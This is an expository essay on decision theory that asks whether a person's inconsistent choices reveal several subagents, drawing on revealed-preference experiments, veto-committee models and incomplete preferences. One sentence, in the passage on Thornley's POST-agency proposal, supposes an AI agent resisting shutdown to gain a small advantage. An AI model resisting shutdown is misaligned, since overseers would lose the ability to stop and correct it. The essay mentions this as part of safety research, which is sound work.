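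Doubling the number of slices adds one ranking. If a plate holds two or more slices from the larger half, the guest chooses from that half, and the rankings that worked for half as many slices still work. They also work if the plate holds none from the larger half. If it holds exactly one, she takes the largest slice from the smaller half, which requires a new ranking that puts that half on top. So if a person always takes the second-best of N options, explaining her choices requires log₂ N rankings, rounded up. Eight options require three rankings and a list of 1,000 wines requires ten, although the person uses only one ranking and one simple rule.

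Explaining the choices of a voter who always picks the middle candidate on a left–right scale takes far more rankings. Kalai and colleagues show that with N candidates it takes more than N − 6√N rankings, which is over 9,400 for 10,000 candidates. They suggest that two fixed, opposite rankings that the voter tries to balance might explain this behaviour better.

A count close to N − 1 explains nothing, because that many rankings would have fitted any other choices just as well. A small count is more informative, but even two rankings cannot be used to predict a choice from a new menu until someone specifies which one applies. The diner's two rankings are appealing partly because the rule for switching between them is so short. Kalai and colleagues admit that their count does not reflect this and call their approach crude. The smallest number of rankings is also hard to find. Apesteguia and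 Ballester show that the problem is NP-complete when the observed choices come from an arbitrary collection of menus, which means there is no known efficient method for solving it.

### Five subagents for every mistake

In the method of Kalai and colleagues, each choice follows just one of the person's rankings. A defender of coalition models might object that real subagents all have a say in every choice. Ambrus and Rozen showed that even a theory of exactly how subagents combine their preferences typically isn't testable unless it also limits the number of subagents.

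A coalition with fixed weights behaves like a single agent, so the rule has to let the weights vary with the menu. One such rule gives a subagent more weight when it sees a bigger difference between the options. Rosenfeld, Oshiba and Singer (2019), in *Predicting Choice with Set-Dependent Aggregation*, trace a rule of this type to a 1969 paper by the psychologist Amos Tversky. In its simplest version, each subagent marks every dish, and its weight is its highest mark on the menu minus its lowest. The dish with the highest weighted total wins. Here are five subagents who obey this rule:

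| Subagent | Chicken | Steak | Frog's legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When the menu has only chicken and steak, the five subagents have weights of 2, 2, 1, 2 and 1, and chicken beats steak by 9 to 7. They have no effect on any other menu because the dishes tie. Chicken and frog's legs get 5 each, steak and frog's legs get 7 each, and all three dishes get 10 each when all are available.

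A sixth subagent gives steak 2, chicken 1 and frog's legs 0, so on its own it would always choose steak over chicken. Adding it to the other five breaks all the ties, so the coalition picks steak from the full menu. It is too weak to overturn the choice of chicken when only chicken and steak are available, so the six together make exactly the diner's choices.

Rosenfeld and colleagues, restating the proof by Ambrus and Rozen, call such a group of subagents a triple basis. The same group can account for the choice from any menu where a person violates contraction consistency. We give the option the person chose chicken's marks, everything else on that menu steak's marks, and everything not on it the marks for frog's legs. If there are several such menus, each gets its own group, and the groups for smaller menus get larger marks so that they override the others. One more subagent decides all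 the remaining choices.

Ambrus and Rozen's *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), the working paper behind the article, shows that at most five subagents per mistake are generally enough for a large class of rules, those whose results don't change when every mark is multiplied by the same number. Someone who makes ten mistakes may need up to 51 subagents, and no set of choices from a finite list of options could refute such a theory. So a good fit is not evidence for a coalition if the theorist could add subagents freely. Ambrus and Rozen conclude that researchers need reliable information on the number of selves. Researchers can count the people in a household, but nobody has an equally good way to count the parts of a person.

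This result has exceptions. The voting model in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots* allows any number of subagents, each of which approves some of the options on a menu. The person selects every option that more than a fixed share of the subagents approve. A subagent that approves an option still approves it when other options are removed from the menu, because their removal can't make it look worse. An option therefore never loses votes when the menu shrinks, and the person's choices satisfy contraction consistency whatever the share. The diner's choices violate contraction consistency, so this model can't explain them with any number of subagents.

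A model can limit the number of preferences and still predict choices almost as accurately. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a model that combines up to 24 scores for each option, with weights that depend on the menu, and found that about 90 per cent of the gain from adding scores came with the first four. The model predicted 45.4 per cent of customers' choices of flights, against 40.3 per cent for the best method that scores each option independently of the menu. For hotels and news articles, its lead was less than half a percentage point. However, the data combine the choices of many customers, so we can't infer from the four scores how many parts each customer has.

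### Two preferences that take turns

Another way to make a coalition theory testable is to allow only two subagents. *Choice via Dual Ownership* (Bhardwaj and LiCalzi, 2026) assigns each menu an "owner", which is one of two preferences, and the person chooses the option that preference ranks highest on that menu. The two owners could be an impulsive self and a reflective self, or a child who decides small matters and a parent who decides large ones.

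Their first lemma shows how to detect a change of owner. Suppose someone chooses an option from a large menu but something else from a smaller menu that still contains it. The two menus must have different owners, because a single owner's favourite on the large menu would also be its favourite on the smaller one. So on this theory every such violation of contraction consistency means the owner has changed, and the diner's two orders must have come from different owners.

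The lemma becomes more powerful when we restrict how ownership can change. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi consider the case where ownership may pass from one subagent to the other as a menu grows, but can't pass back as it grows further. They prove that a person's choices fit this theory exactly when those choices satisfy a condition called Weak-alpha. Under Weak-alpha, if a person violates contraction consistency between a large menu and a smaller one inside it, there is no further violation as the smaller menu shrinks. So along any chain of menus, each inside the next, the person can violate contraction consistency at most once.

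Suppose the diner would switch back to chicken if snails were also on the menu. He would then choose chicken from chicken and steak, steak once frog's legs are added, and chicken again once snails are added too. These choices contain two violations along one chain, which Weak-alpha forbids. Two subagents could still produce them if control could pass back and forth, so the choices would refute a theory about how two subagents share control without refuting the claim that the diner has two.

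Testing the theory requires at least four options, because Weak-alpha permits every possible pattern of choices among three. Four options form 11 menus of two or more, and there are 20,736 possible patterns of choices across those menus. A single strict ranking can produce 24 of these patterns, or about 0.1 per cent. Weak-alpha permits 2,808, or 13.5 per cent, so a theory with two owners and one handover still makes fairly strong predictions.

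### Two criteria that look like three owners

A person can also use two criteria one after the other in a single choice, with no change of owner. The economists Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti proposed a model in 2007 in which the person uses one criterion to shorten the menu and another to choose from what is left. Bhardwaj and LiCalzi give an example with five options that shows how misleading it can be to count owners here.

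Suppose a shopper is choosing among five coats. They like the black one (100 euros) best, then the blue (90), green (75), red (50) and grey (65). The shopper rejects any coat that costs over 30 euros more than another coat on the rack, then takes their favourite of the rest.

| Coats on the rack | Too expensive | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Black, blue, green | None | Black |
| Black, blue, green, grey | Black | Blue |
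| Black, blue, green, grey, red | Black and blue | Green |

The shopper chooses a different coat from each of the three racks, and all three coats hang on the smallest rack. By the lemma, any two of these racks must have different owners, so the theory requires three owners. Yet the shopper applied the same two criteria to every rack, and neither criterion ever replaced the other.

The number of rankings needed to fit a person's choices is therefore a poor guide to the number of parts in that person. This shopper has two criteria, but fitting the choices takes three rankings. A drinker who orders the second-cheapest of 1,000 wines has a single ranking, but fitting the choices takes ten. The donor with a fixed moral standard has two motives, but one ranking is enough.

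Experiments suggest that a single ranking can explain most people's choices when the options are few and familiar. In *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice*, Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) analysed data that Manzini had collected from members of an online knitting community. In one experiment, 277 people chose from all 11 possible menus of two or more dresses, drawn from a set of four knitted dresses. For 195 of them, or 70.4 per cent, a single strict ranking fitted every choice. If people chose at random, such a ranking would fit only about one in 864 of them. In another experiment, 336 people chose among five ponchos from 16 menus, and a single ranking fitted the choices of half of them.

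Akgün and Gerasimou then tried other models on the 82 people in the dress experiment whose choices no single ranking fitted. A model in which the person applies two criteria in sequence fitted only four of them exactly, but came within one choice of fitting another 53. A model of a single agent with limited attention, who has one ranking but overlooks some of the options, fitted 75. However, the attention model also fits far more random choice patterns. Limited attention does better if we subtract the share of random patterns that a model fits from the share of people it fits, but two criteria in sequence do better if we divide instead, so the experiment doesn't settle which model is right.

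### Bargaining between two selves

A compromise is difficult to explain if one subagent always gets its favourite. Suppose two flats have the same rent, but flat A has better schools nearby and flat B is closer to work. In experiments of this kind, about half of people typically choose each. Experimenters then offer another group the same two flats plus a third, C. In what psychologists call the attraction effect, C is slightly worse than B in both respects but still closer to work than A, and most people choose B. In the compromise effect, C is closer to work than B but has worse schools, and most people again choose B, which is now the middle option.

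de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, explain both effects as a bargain between two selves, one for each attribute. Each self scores a flat by counting how many flats on the menu it ranks lower. The person then chooses the flat whose lower score is highest. In other words, if the two selves don't agree on a favourite, they look for a flat that both put in their top two, then in their top three, and so on. With only A and B available, each flat has a lower score of 0, so they tie. The table gives the scores once C arrives, with the work score first and the school score second.

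| Flat | C is worse than B in both respects | C is closer to work than B but has worse schools |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| B | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| C | 1 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

In both cases B's lower score is 1 and every other flat's is 0. The Nash bargain described earlier gives each option a fixed value and so behaves like a single agent. Here a flat's score depends on which other flats are available, so adding C can break the tie between A and B.

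If the two selves instead took turns deciding, the person would never choose B when C is at the far extreme, because B is then neither self's favourite. People do choose B, which counts against taking turns, provided we know in advance that one self cares only about work and the other only about schools. If we can invent the rankings afterwards, two rankings can fit any choices among three flats.

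The bargaining model makes predictions even if it allows any number of selves. In this model, a person picks chicken over steak, with no tie, only if every self prefers chicken. Chicken then scores higher than steak with every self on any menu, so adding frog's legs could never make the person choose steak. The diner's choices therefore contradict this model too. De Clippel and Eliaz show that if a person's choices fit the two-self version, an observer can recover the two rankings almost completely but can't tell which self has which ranking.

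The two effects also have single-agent explanations. The economist Emir Kamenica showed in 2008 that rational but uninformed shoppers can behave this way in some markets, because they learn something about the products from the range a seller offers. This resembles Sen's explanation of the diner. De Clippel and Eliaz object that people show both effects in experiments with no seller to learn from. That weakens Kamenica's explanation, though people may bring their shopping habits into the laboratory.

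The bargaining model has its own weakness, since it counts places in a ranking and ignores how far apart the options are. Suppose one option is rated 100 on one attribute and 1 on another, and a second option is rated 1 and 100. A third option rated 50 on both is an attractive compromise. An option rated 2 on both would also be in the middle of both rankings, so the model predicts that people would choose it just as readily, which de Clippel and Eliaz themselves doubt. Scoring each option on each attribute by its total distance from lower-ranked options would not be enough to fix this, because the lower score of the option rated 2 on both would still beat the other options' lower scores. They therefore suggest also giving some weight to each option's higher score. If the lower score counts for three quarters and the higher score for one quarter, an option with the same rating on both attributes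 wins only if that rating is above about 41, so the person would choose the option rated 50 on both but not the one rated 2.

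## A person who will not swap one pizza for another: committees with a veto

The choosers so far started with nothing and picked something from a menu, but people also have to decide whether to give up what they already have. John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019), an essay on LessWrong, describes someone who won't swap a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. They would swap a plain cheese pizza for either, and would swap either for a pizza with both toppings.

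An indifferent person would swap pepperoni for mushroom, or mushroom for pepperoni, in return for any small bonus. This person may seem indifferent, but suppose they like garlic dip and still keep the pepperoni pizza when the mushroom one comes with free dip, and keep the mushroom pizza when the pepperoni one does. No utility function fits these refusals. Since the person likes the dip, the first refusal implies that plain pepperoni scores higher than plain mushroom, and the second implies the opposite.

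The argument depends on the dip. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by Wentworth and David Lorell, shows that a utility function can represent the example with the four original pizzas if pepperoni and mushroom get equal scores and the person doesn't bother to swap when there is nothing to gain. Preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, the person neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. The best sign of this is refusing to swap even for an improved alternative.

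The person's preferences don't form a cycle either, and this protects them from traders. Someone who prefers ramen to fish, fish to salad and salad to ramen, and who pays a cent for each improvement, can spend three cents and end up with the dish they started with. A trader could repeat this until the money ran out, so philosophers call the scheme a money pump. The pizza owner only accepts swaps from cheese to one topping and from one topping to two, so no series of swaps brings them back to where they started.

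Revealed-preference tests that ignore what the person was holding still count the refusals as inconsistent. Keeping pepperoni when mushroom with dip was available reveals a preference for pepperoni over plain mushroom, and the other refusal reveals the opposite. So a person can fail GARP even though no trader could take their money in this way.

### A committee of two

Wentworth explains the refusals with a committee whose members must all agree to a swap. One member cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

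| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a swap if at least one member gains and neither loses. It will swap cheese for pepperoni or mushroom, but the pepperoni member vetoes a move from pepperoni to mushroom and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse. Although each member has an ordinary utility function, the committee has incomplete preferences.

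Wentworth claims that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, as long as they contain no cycles. To build one, we can list every complete ranking consistent with the person's preferences and give each ranking to one member. If the person prefers one pizza to another, every member agrees. If the person leaves two pizzas unranked, some members prefer the first and some the second, so whichever pizza the person has, at least one member vetoes the swap.

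A much smaller committee is often enough. The smallest number of members needed is the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizzas in the table. If we add ham as a third topping and the person's only preference is for more toppings on the same pizza, the order dimension is three. Some member must rank ham alone above pepperoni with mushroom, or the committee would agree to trade the first for the second. For the same reason, some member must rank pepperoni alone above ham with mushroom, and some member must rank mushroom alone above ham with pepperoni. No member can hold two of these rankings, because the result would be circular. For example, a member with the first two would rank ham above pepperoni with mushroom, which beats pepperoni, which beats ham with mushroom, which beats ham. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

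The claim also assumes that preferences are transitive. If a person would swap cheese for pepperoni and pepperoni for both toppings, they must also accept a direct swap from cheese to both. No such committee could represent someone who refused the direct swap.

### From pizzas to people

Missing preferences also help explain choices that depend on the past. Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. We can remove the contradiction by treating "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" as different states. The traveller can't move directly from one to the other and so has no preference between them, and a committee can again represent the choices.

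Wentworth's main example is a financial market, where the distribution of wealth has the same role as the traveller's history. Suppose Alice spends two thirds of her money on peppers and the rest on mushrooms, while Bob does the reverse. If Alice has 900 euros and Bob has 300, together they buy 700 euros' worth of peppers. If their wealth is the other way round, they buy 500 euros' worth, although prices and total wealth are the same. A single shopper with fixed tastes and 1,200 euros would normally buy the same basket both times. The traders would never agree to exchange fortunes, so the market keeps whichever distribution it has, just as the owner of a pepperoni pizza keeps that pizza.

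Wentworth then applies the argument to people. Evolution and competition select against people whom others can exploit, but there is no particular reason they should select against people whose choices depend on their past. Human choices seem to depend heavily on the past. Wentworth therefore proposes that people behave approximately like committees of utility maximisers. If a computer could one day read the full wiring of a brain, Wentworth would bet that it would find several such maximisers negotiating, rather than one.

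The theorem shows that a committee would make the same swaps as the person, but not that the person contains a committee. A person might also refuse to swap pizzas because they have never tried the mushroom one, because comparing the two takes more effort than it is worth, or because they are attached to the pizza they already have.

These explanations make different predictions. A free taste should end a refusal caused by missing information, and more time should help someone who finds the comparison hard. Someone who is merely attached to what they own should rank the pizzas before owning either, and so choose the same one whenever they start with nothing. The committee has no ranking of pepperoni and mushroom, so when it starts with nothing, its choice should depend on whatever breaks the deadlock.

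One commenter worried that nearly any behaviour might fit some committee, and noted that people who talk about subagents usually mean more than that some preferences are missing. Wentworth replied that ruling out cycles is a serious restriction, and a count of the possible patterns supports him. Four options form six pairs, and for each pair a person can prefer one option, prefer the other, or refuse to swap in either direction. That makes 729 patterns, of which veto committees can produce 219, or 30 per cent. With six options, they can produce less than 1 per cent. The committee model is therefore testable, though a single strict ranking is far more restrictive, allowing only 24 of the 729 patterns.

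Wentworth's answer about mechanism is less convincing. He conjectures that evolution would favour brains built from subagents, because changing the subagents never creates a cycle, while most changes to other designs would. But changing a single utility function never creates a cycle either, so this is no reason to expect several subagents rather than one agent.

Another commenter pointed out that the refusal to trade comes mostly from the veto. Suppose one part of a person wants to work and another wants friendship, and the second part can stop the work when its own wish is neglected. The person who only works burns out, then turns to friends, and finally manages both. Each state gives way to the next, so the person behaves as if they had one complete ranking, despite having two subagents. Wentworth agreed that the structure matters most, and suggested that vetoes fit people asked to trade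 away something they hold sacred.

### A contract between the members

Nate Soares, an AI researcher, objected that competent members would not let their vetoes leave them worse off. Suppose a market is offered two trades. The first takes one pepper from Alice and gives Bob two mushrooms. The second gives Alice three peppers and takes two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first and Bob the second. If they accepted both and Alice then gave Bob a pepper, each would end up one pepper richer.

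Wentworth came to agree, and *Why Not Subagents?* turns the objection into an argument that incomplete preferences are unstable. In its example, David and John share a pizza and each can veto any swap. They value the toppings as follows:

| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they may never get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. John vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. They could sign a contract to give up those two vetoes.

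Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes. Suppose they start with mushroom on 20 per cent of evenings and anchovy on the other 80 per cent. Each evening they receive one offer, either anchovy in place of mushroom or pepperoni in place of anchovy. If both give up their vetoes completely, John gains a lot but David loses, because David gives up anchovy far more often than he gets it. They can fix this by drawing lots before the first offer, so that David gives up his veto with probability only one quarter.

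| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | David's average | John's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| David's veto depends on the draw | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.4 |

With the draw, they get anchovy as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom. Both gain 0.2 on average. Whatever the result, they then act as one agent. If David loses his veto, their joint ranking is sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. If he keeps it, pepperoni and anchovy tie for second place.

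Wentworth and Lorell argue that this works in general. If a committee prefers B to A but can't rank C against either, its members can give up vetoes at random so that the committee ends up with C as often as before, and with B instead of A some of the time. If no three options fit this pattern, a utility function already represents the committee's preferences. So a committee whose members can make any contract they like should end up as a single agent, unless their bargaining breaks down.

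The argument requires the members to expect the same offers, though if they disagree they may be able to use bets or insurance instead. They must look ahead when they sign the contract, even though in this example they judge each swap only by its immediate result. The offers that would compensate each member must also have a real chance of coming. Commenters on *Why Not Subagents?* added that some losses are irreversible, since nobody can compensate John for giving up his life, and that making contracts takes resources. Bargaining can also fail when members hide how much they want something.

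For a person, the most doubtful condition is that the subagents can make binding promises. Thin subagents, which are only rankings, can't promise anything. Wentworth had earlier remarked that the pancreas and the thalamus don't make side deals over energy, and Soares accepted that many real systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps. The contract argument therefore applies best to thick subagents, and people who have them should gradually lose their gaps in preference wherever the same offers recur.

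### Keeping options unranked without losing anything

The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in the comments that the problem the contract solves arises only when the veto is used short-sightedly. Suppose the person with the mushroom pizza can first swap it for pepperoni, and then swap the pepperoni for mushroom with dip. Someone who judges each swap separately refuses the first and ends up with plain mushroom, although they could have had mushroom with dip.

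Thornley proposes the Caprice Rule. A person following it never chooses a series of trades if another available series ends in something that every member ranks at least as high and at least one ranks higher. The person may choose freely among the rest. They accept the pepperoni, and then either keep it or take the mushroom with dip. They never end up with plain mushroom, and they still have no preference between pepperoni and mushroom.

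Thornley concludes that the possible loss gives people no reason to complete their preferences, whether or not they foresee the later offer. Those who foresee it can avoid the loss by following the rule, and those who don't won't realise they missed anything. Thornley acknowledges that pressure could still come from outside. Evolution, or the designer of a machine, could favour complete preferences in agents that don't look ahead.

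Wentworth answered that people who look ahead may still not know which offers will come. When someone offers David and John anchovy for their mushroom pizza, they don't know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni. Thornley extended the rule to such cases by treating the first swap as a gamble. Someone who can't rank a career as an accountant against one as a musician may also be unable to rank accountancy against a gamble that usually leads to music but sometimes to accountancy with an extra dollar.

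Another commenter objected that the gamble never turns out worse than accountancy and sometimes turns out better. But "never worse" includes outcomes the person can't rank. Thornley showed that anyone who always prefers such gambles ends up with cyclic preferences, which seems a good reason to reject the commenter's principle.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley with formal proofs that people with incomplete preferences can avoid both sure losses and missed sure gains by considering whole plans and using their earlier options to break ties. It also explains why following one plan doesn't complete a person's preferences. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water may pick the hay at random and set off towards it. An observer can then predict where it will end up, but would be wrong to conclude that it prefers hay.

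On this view, someone with incomplete preferences need not refuse to swap. Someone following the Caprice Rule might swap pepperoni for mushroom, swap back, and then refuse mushroom with dip. Thornley argues that complete preferences can't explain this, but another commenter replied that a person who wanted pepperoni all along could have taken a roundabout route to it. Repeating the offers from different starting points would help settle who is right.

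In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training artificial agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they don't resist being shut down. An agent that was merely indifferent about when it shut down might resist to gain any small advantage.

### Coalitions as the basic model

In 2025, Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, went further than Wentworth and proposed understanding intelligent agents in general as coalitions of subagents, which may themselves be coalitions. In the standard model, a group of expected-utility maximisers can become one agent by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. Ngo thinks this is too inflexible. If Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, maximising the sum gives all the cake to one of them, unless the weights make every division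 equally good. In that case, the smallest incentive could lead the merged agent to take all of one person's cake.

They could toss a coin for the cake, but an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results, and the loser would be tempted to break the agreement. Members may also lie about what they want. Ngo therefore expects sensible coalitions to agree on procedures that give each member a reason to cooperate. For example, two people can divide a cake by letting one cut it and the other choose a piece. For more complex agents, Ngo suggests combining the subagents' predictions through a market, choosing actions by auction and settling values by a vote.

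One critic answered that if Alice's utility is proportional to her cake, she should accept a coin flip between getting none and getting slightly more than twice as much. Alice and Bob could then agree to give all the cake to whoever was easier to supply. Ngo replied that this would give both a strong reason to mislead each other about how hard they were to supply, and that the loser would still want to break the deal.

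Another critic pointed out that simple chess programs pursue goals without any subagents, and that a successful coalition may be hard to tell from a single agent. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, looks like one jellyfish but is a colony of specialised organisms. Ngo expects the two models to agree about agents that plan almost perfectly, and the coalition model to describe less perfect planners better. That is plausible for people, who often hold conflicting goals, but Ngo describes the theory as a rough sketch and offers no experiment comparing its predictions about human choices with those of a single-agent model.

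### When a person cannot decide

Experimenters usually make people choose one of two options, which hides any gaps in their preferences. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) examines what this loses in studies of how people want automated systems to make decisions, such as who should receive a kidney. In its model, one person has several priorities, each with its own complete ranking and its own authority. The priorities are thin subagents, and the model keeps the evidence for each option separate instead of combining it into one score.

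For each option, the model multiplies the strength of every priority that favours it by that priority's weight and adds the results. If the total for both options together is low, the person is indifferent. If the total is high but the two sides are close, the person is in conflict. Suppose a runaway trolley will hit one of two things and the person can save the other. The person gives equal weight to saving many people and to protecting family, and the numbers show how strongly these priorities support each side:

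| What to save | For the first | For the second | Total | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 strangers or one's mother | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Conflict |
| Ten strangers or one | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Save the ten |
| A plastic bag or an old sandwich | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Indifference |

Here a total below 0.25 counts as indifference, and a difference of less than a quarter of the total counts as conflict. In a model that keeps only the difference, the choice involving one's mother looks much like the choice involving the sandwich. Someone forced to answer may pick at random in both cases, so the answers won't show that only one choice was painful.

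Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people who had to choose even when they were undecided. Some tossed a coin, some followed their most important priority, and some favoured whoever resembled them. A program that treated every answer as a real preference misjudged the weights of their priorities by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. It still predicted good choices in most cases, losing 0.5 to 2.6 per cent of the available utility on average, but in the worst cases it lost 17 to 39 per cent. A model can therefore predict most of a person's choices well while misjudging how much they care about each priority.

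The program's error was much smaller when the simulated people could report indecision. In one setting with moderate indecision, it fell to 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 2. When they always chose, the error was still 0.16, even though their answers fit the program's assumptions exactly. Letting them say whether they felt conflict or indifference barely changed how fast the program learned. Flanigan and Si still think the distinction is useful, because indifference shows where a person is flexible and conflict shows where a choice is morally difficult.

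Asking about one case at a time can completely hide a priority, even if the person is never undecided. Suppose someone decides whether a relative or a stranger receives a benefit in each of two cases. They care almost entirely about equal shares and only slightly about the relative. To keep the shares equal, the first benefit should go to whoever doesn't get the second. When each question leaves the other case open, equality gives no reason to choose either person, so the slight preference for the relative decides both answers. A program that learns from those answers gives both benefits to the relative.

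Some evidence suggests that real people experience this kind of conflict. Flanigan and Si analysed 20 interviews in which people made three comparisons between possible kidney recipients. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, and eight did so in at least two comparisons. The signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech, so these counts may overstate how many people were in conflict. The simulations also assume that people report indecision accurately, but real people might report it to avoid the effort of deciding.

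One interviewee, choosing between a recipient with a child and another who would live longer, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Two nearly equal scores can't explain that, since someone sure that two options are almost equally good has little to lose by choosing either. A person with a single ranking could still lose sleep if they feared one option was much better but didn't know which. More information about the recipients should relieve that worry, but it might not resolve a conflict between two priorities.

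## Dutch adults dividing tokens: how consistent one person's choices are

To measure how consistent a person is, researchers need that person to make many choices from menus the researchers control. For *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues collected 25 such choices from each of 1,182 adults in 2009. They belonged to an internet panel that represents the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands, according to Silverman's *Decisionmaking Quality* (2015).

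In each round, a participant divided tokens between a blue account and a red one by clicking on a line that showed the possible divisions. One line might offer 20 blue tokens with 41 red ones, or 55.4 blue with 17.6 red. The computer then picked one account at random, with equal chances, and only the tokens in that account counted. After the last round, it picked one round at random and paid 1 euro for every 4 tokens. The slope of the line changed from round to round, and with it the number of red tokens gained by giving up a blue one. The two accounts therefore work like two goods with changing prices, so GARP applies to them as it does to apples and pears. The chances stayed the same throughout, so changing beliefs are unlikely to explain inconsistent choices.

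### A score between 0 and 1

Choi and colleagues measured each participant's consistency with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). They shrank every budget to the same fraction e of its real size and counted a choice as revealing a preference only over options that the person could have afforded with the smaller budget. The score is the largest e at which no violation of GARP remains.

The shopper with apples and pears spent 10 euros each time and passed over a basket that cost 8. If e is 0.9, each budget shrinks to 9 euros, which still more than covers the other basket, so the contradiction remains. If e is 0.8, each budget is 8 euros, just enough for the other basket. The purchases then show only that each basket is at least as good as the other, which is consistent with GARP, so the score is 0.8. This means one utility function fits the purchases if we let the shopper waste up to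 a fifth of the money. If the other basket had cost 9.50 euros on one of the two occasions, the score would have been 0.95, because breaking a cycle at one point is enough to remove the contradiction.

The Dutch participants had a mean score of 0.881 and a median of 0.930. A quarter scored 0.808 or less, about as low as the fruit shopper, and a tenth scored 0.676 or less. 269 people (22.8 per cent) never violated GARP. Choi and colleagues also simulated 25,000 people who chose points on the lines at random. All of them violated GARP, and their mean score was 0.659. More than half of the real participants scored above 0.925, compared with only about 5 per cent of the simulated ones.

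More consistent participants were also richer. Choi and colleagues found that a consistency score one standard deviation higher (0.141 points) was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth among people with similar income, education and family structure. Silverman gives the estimate behind the upper figure, which is based on 517 observations and has a margin of error from about 3 to about 35 per cent. Controlling for past income and risk tolerance barely changed the estimate. Inconsistent choices may cost people money, or some other ability may improve both their choices and their finances.

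### What a high score rules out

A perfect score doesn't require careful thought. Someone who puts every token in the blue account in all 25 rounds scores 1, and so does someone who always puts equal amounts in both accounts, because a simple utility function fits each habit. But always choosing blue is a poor habit, because when the options run from 60 blue tokens to 100 red ones, choosing 100 red gives the same chance of winning a larger amount.

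Choi and colleagues also calculated a score that detects this mistake. They added a mirror image of each choice, with the colours swapped, to each person's data. The mirror image of taking 60 blue tokens from that line is taking 60 red tokens from a line that runs from 100 blue to 60 red. On each line, the tokens chosen on the other line would have used only 60 per cent of the budget, so the score falls from 1 to 0.6.

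Switching between very different preferences can lower even the ordinary score a lot. Suppose a bold subagent puts everything into the account with the better rate, and a cautious one always equalises the accounts. In one round, the line runs from 60 blue tokens to 50 red ones, and the bold subagent takes 60 blue. In another, the line runs from 100 blue to 20 red, and the cautious subagent takes 16.7 of each. The cautious division would have used only 61 per cent of the first budget, and 60 blue tokens would have used only 60 per cent of the second. These two rounds alone lower the score to 0.61, below the scores of at least nine tenths of the Dutch participants. There would have been no violation if the subagents had swapped rounds, but their choices would probably produce one somewhere in 25 rounds.

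A high score is therefore good evidence against frequent switching between preferences as different as these. It is weak evidence against rare switching or switching between similar preferences, and no evidence against a coalition with fixed weights, which would score 1. A low score is ambiguous too, because it could come from one careless agent. Choi and colleagues also simulated people who maximise a single utility function but make mistakes, and who are less likely to make a mistake the more utility it would lose them. As these simulated people become more careless, their choices approach those of the random choosers.

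### Shoppers who might be choosing at random

Economists often count a score of 0.95 as high enough, although Hal Varian, who suggested the threshold, admitted that his reasons were mainly sentimental. *Are Consumers (Approximately) Rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard, which assumes that a person buys at random unless the purchases provide strong evidence otherwise.

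Their test keeps each budget but shuffles the proportions in which the person bought the goods across occasions. The fruit shopper bought two apples per pear on the first occasion and two pears per apple on the second. If these proportions are swapped, the first 10 euros would buy 2.5 apples and 5 pears, and the second 10 euros would buy 5 apples and 2.5 pears. Neither basket would have been affordable on the other occasion, so the score rises from 0.8 to 1. The real purchases are less consistent than the shuffled ones, so they give no reason to reject randomness. With more purchases, the test rejects randomness if at most 5 per cent of the shuffles score at least as high as the real data.

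The 2021 working version, *Are consumers rational?*, applies the test to two experiments on sharing money and to supermarket records from the early 1990s:

| People | Choices per person | Share for whom the test rejects randomness |
|---|---|---|
| 76 people dividing money between themselves and one other | 50 | 82% |
| 65 people dividing money among themselves and two others | 50 | 92% |
| 494 supermarket shoppers | Up to 26 four-week periods | 30% |

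The supermarket shoppers had a mean score of 0.95, higher than the Dutch participants, yet the test could distinguish fewer than a third of them from random buyers. A shopper who buys nearly the same mix of food every month will score well however we shuffle the months. When Cherchye and colleagues tested a narrower theory, in which each euro left over after buying food adds the same amount to utility, they could distinguish 39 per cent of shoppers from random buyers.

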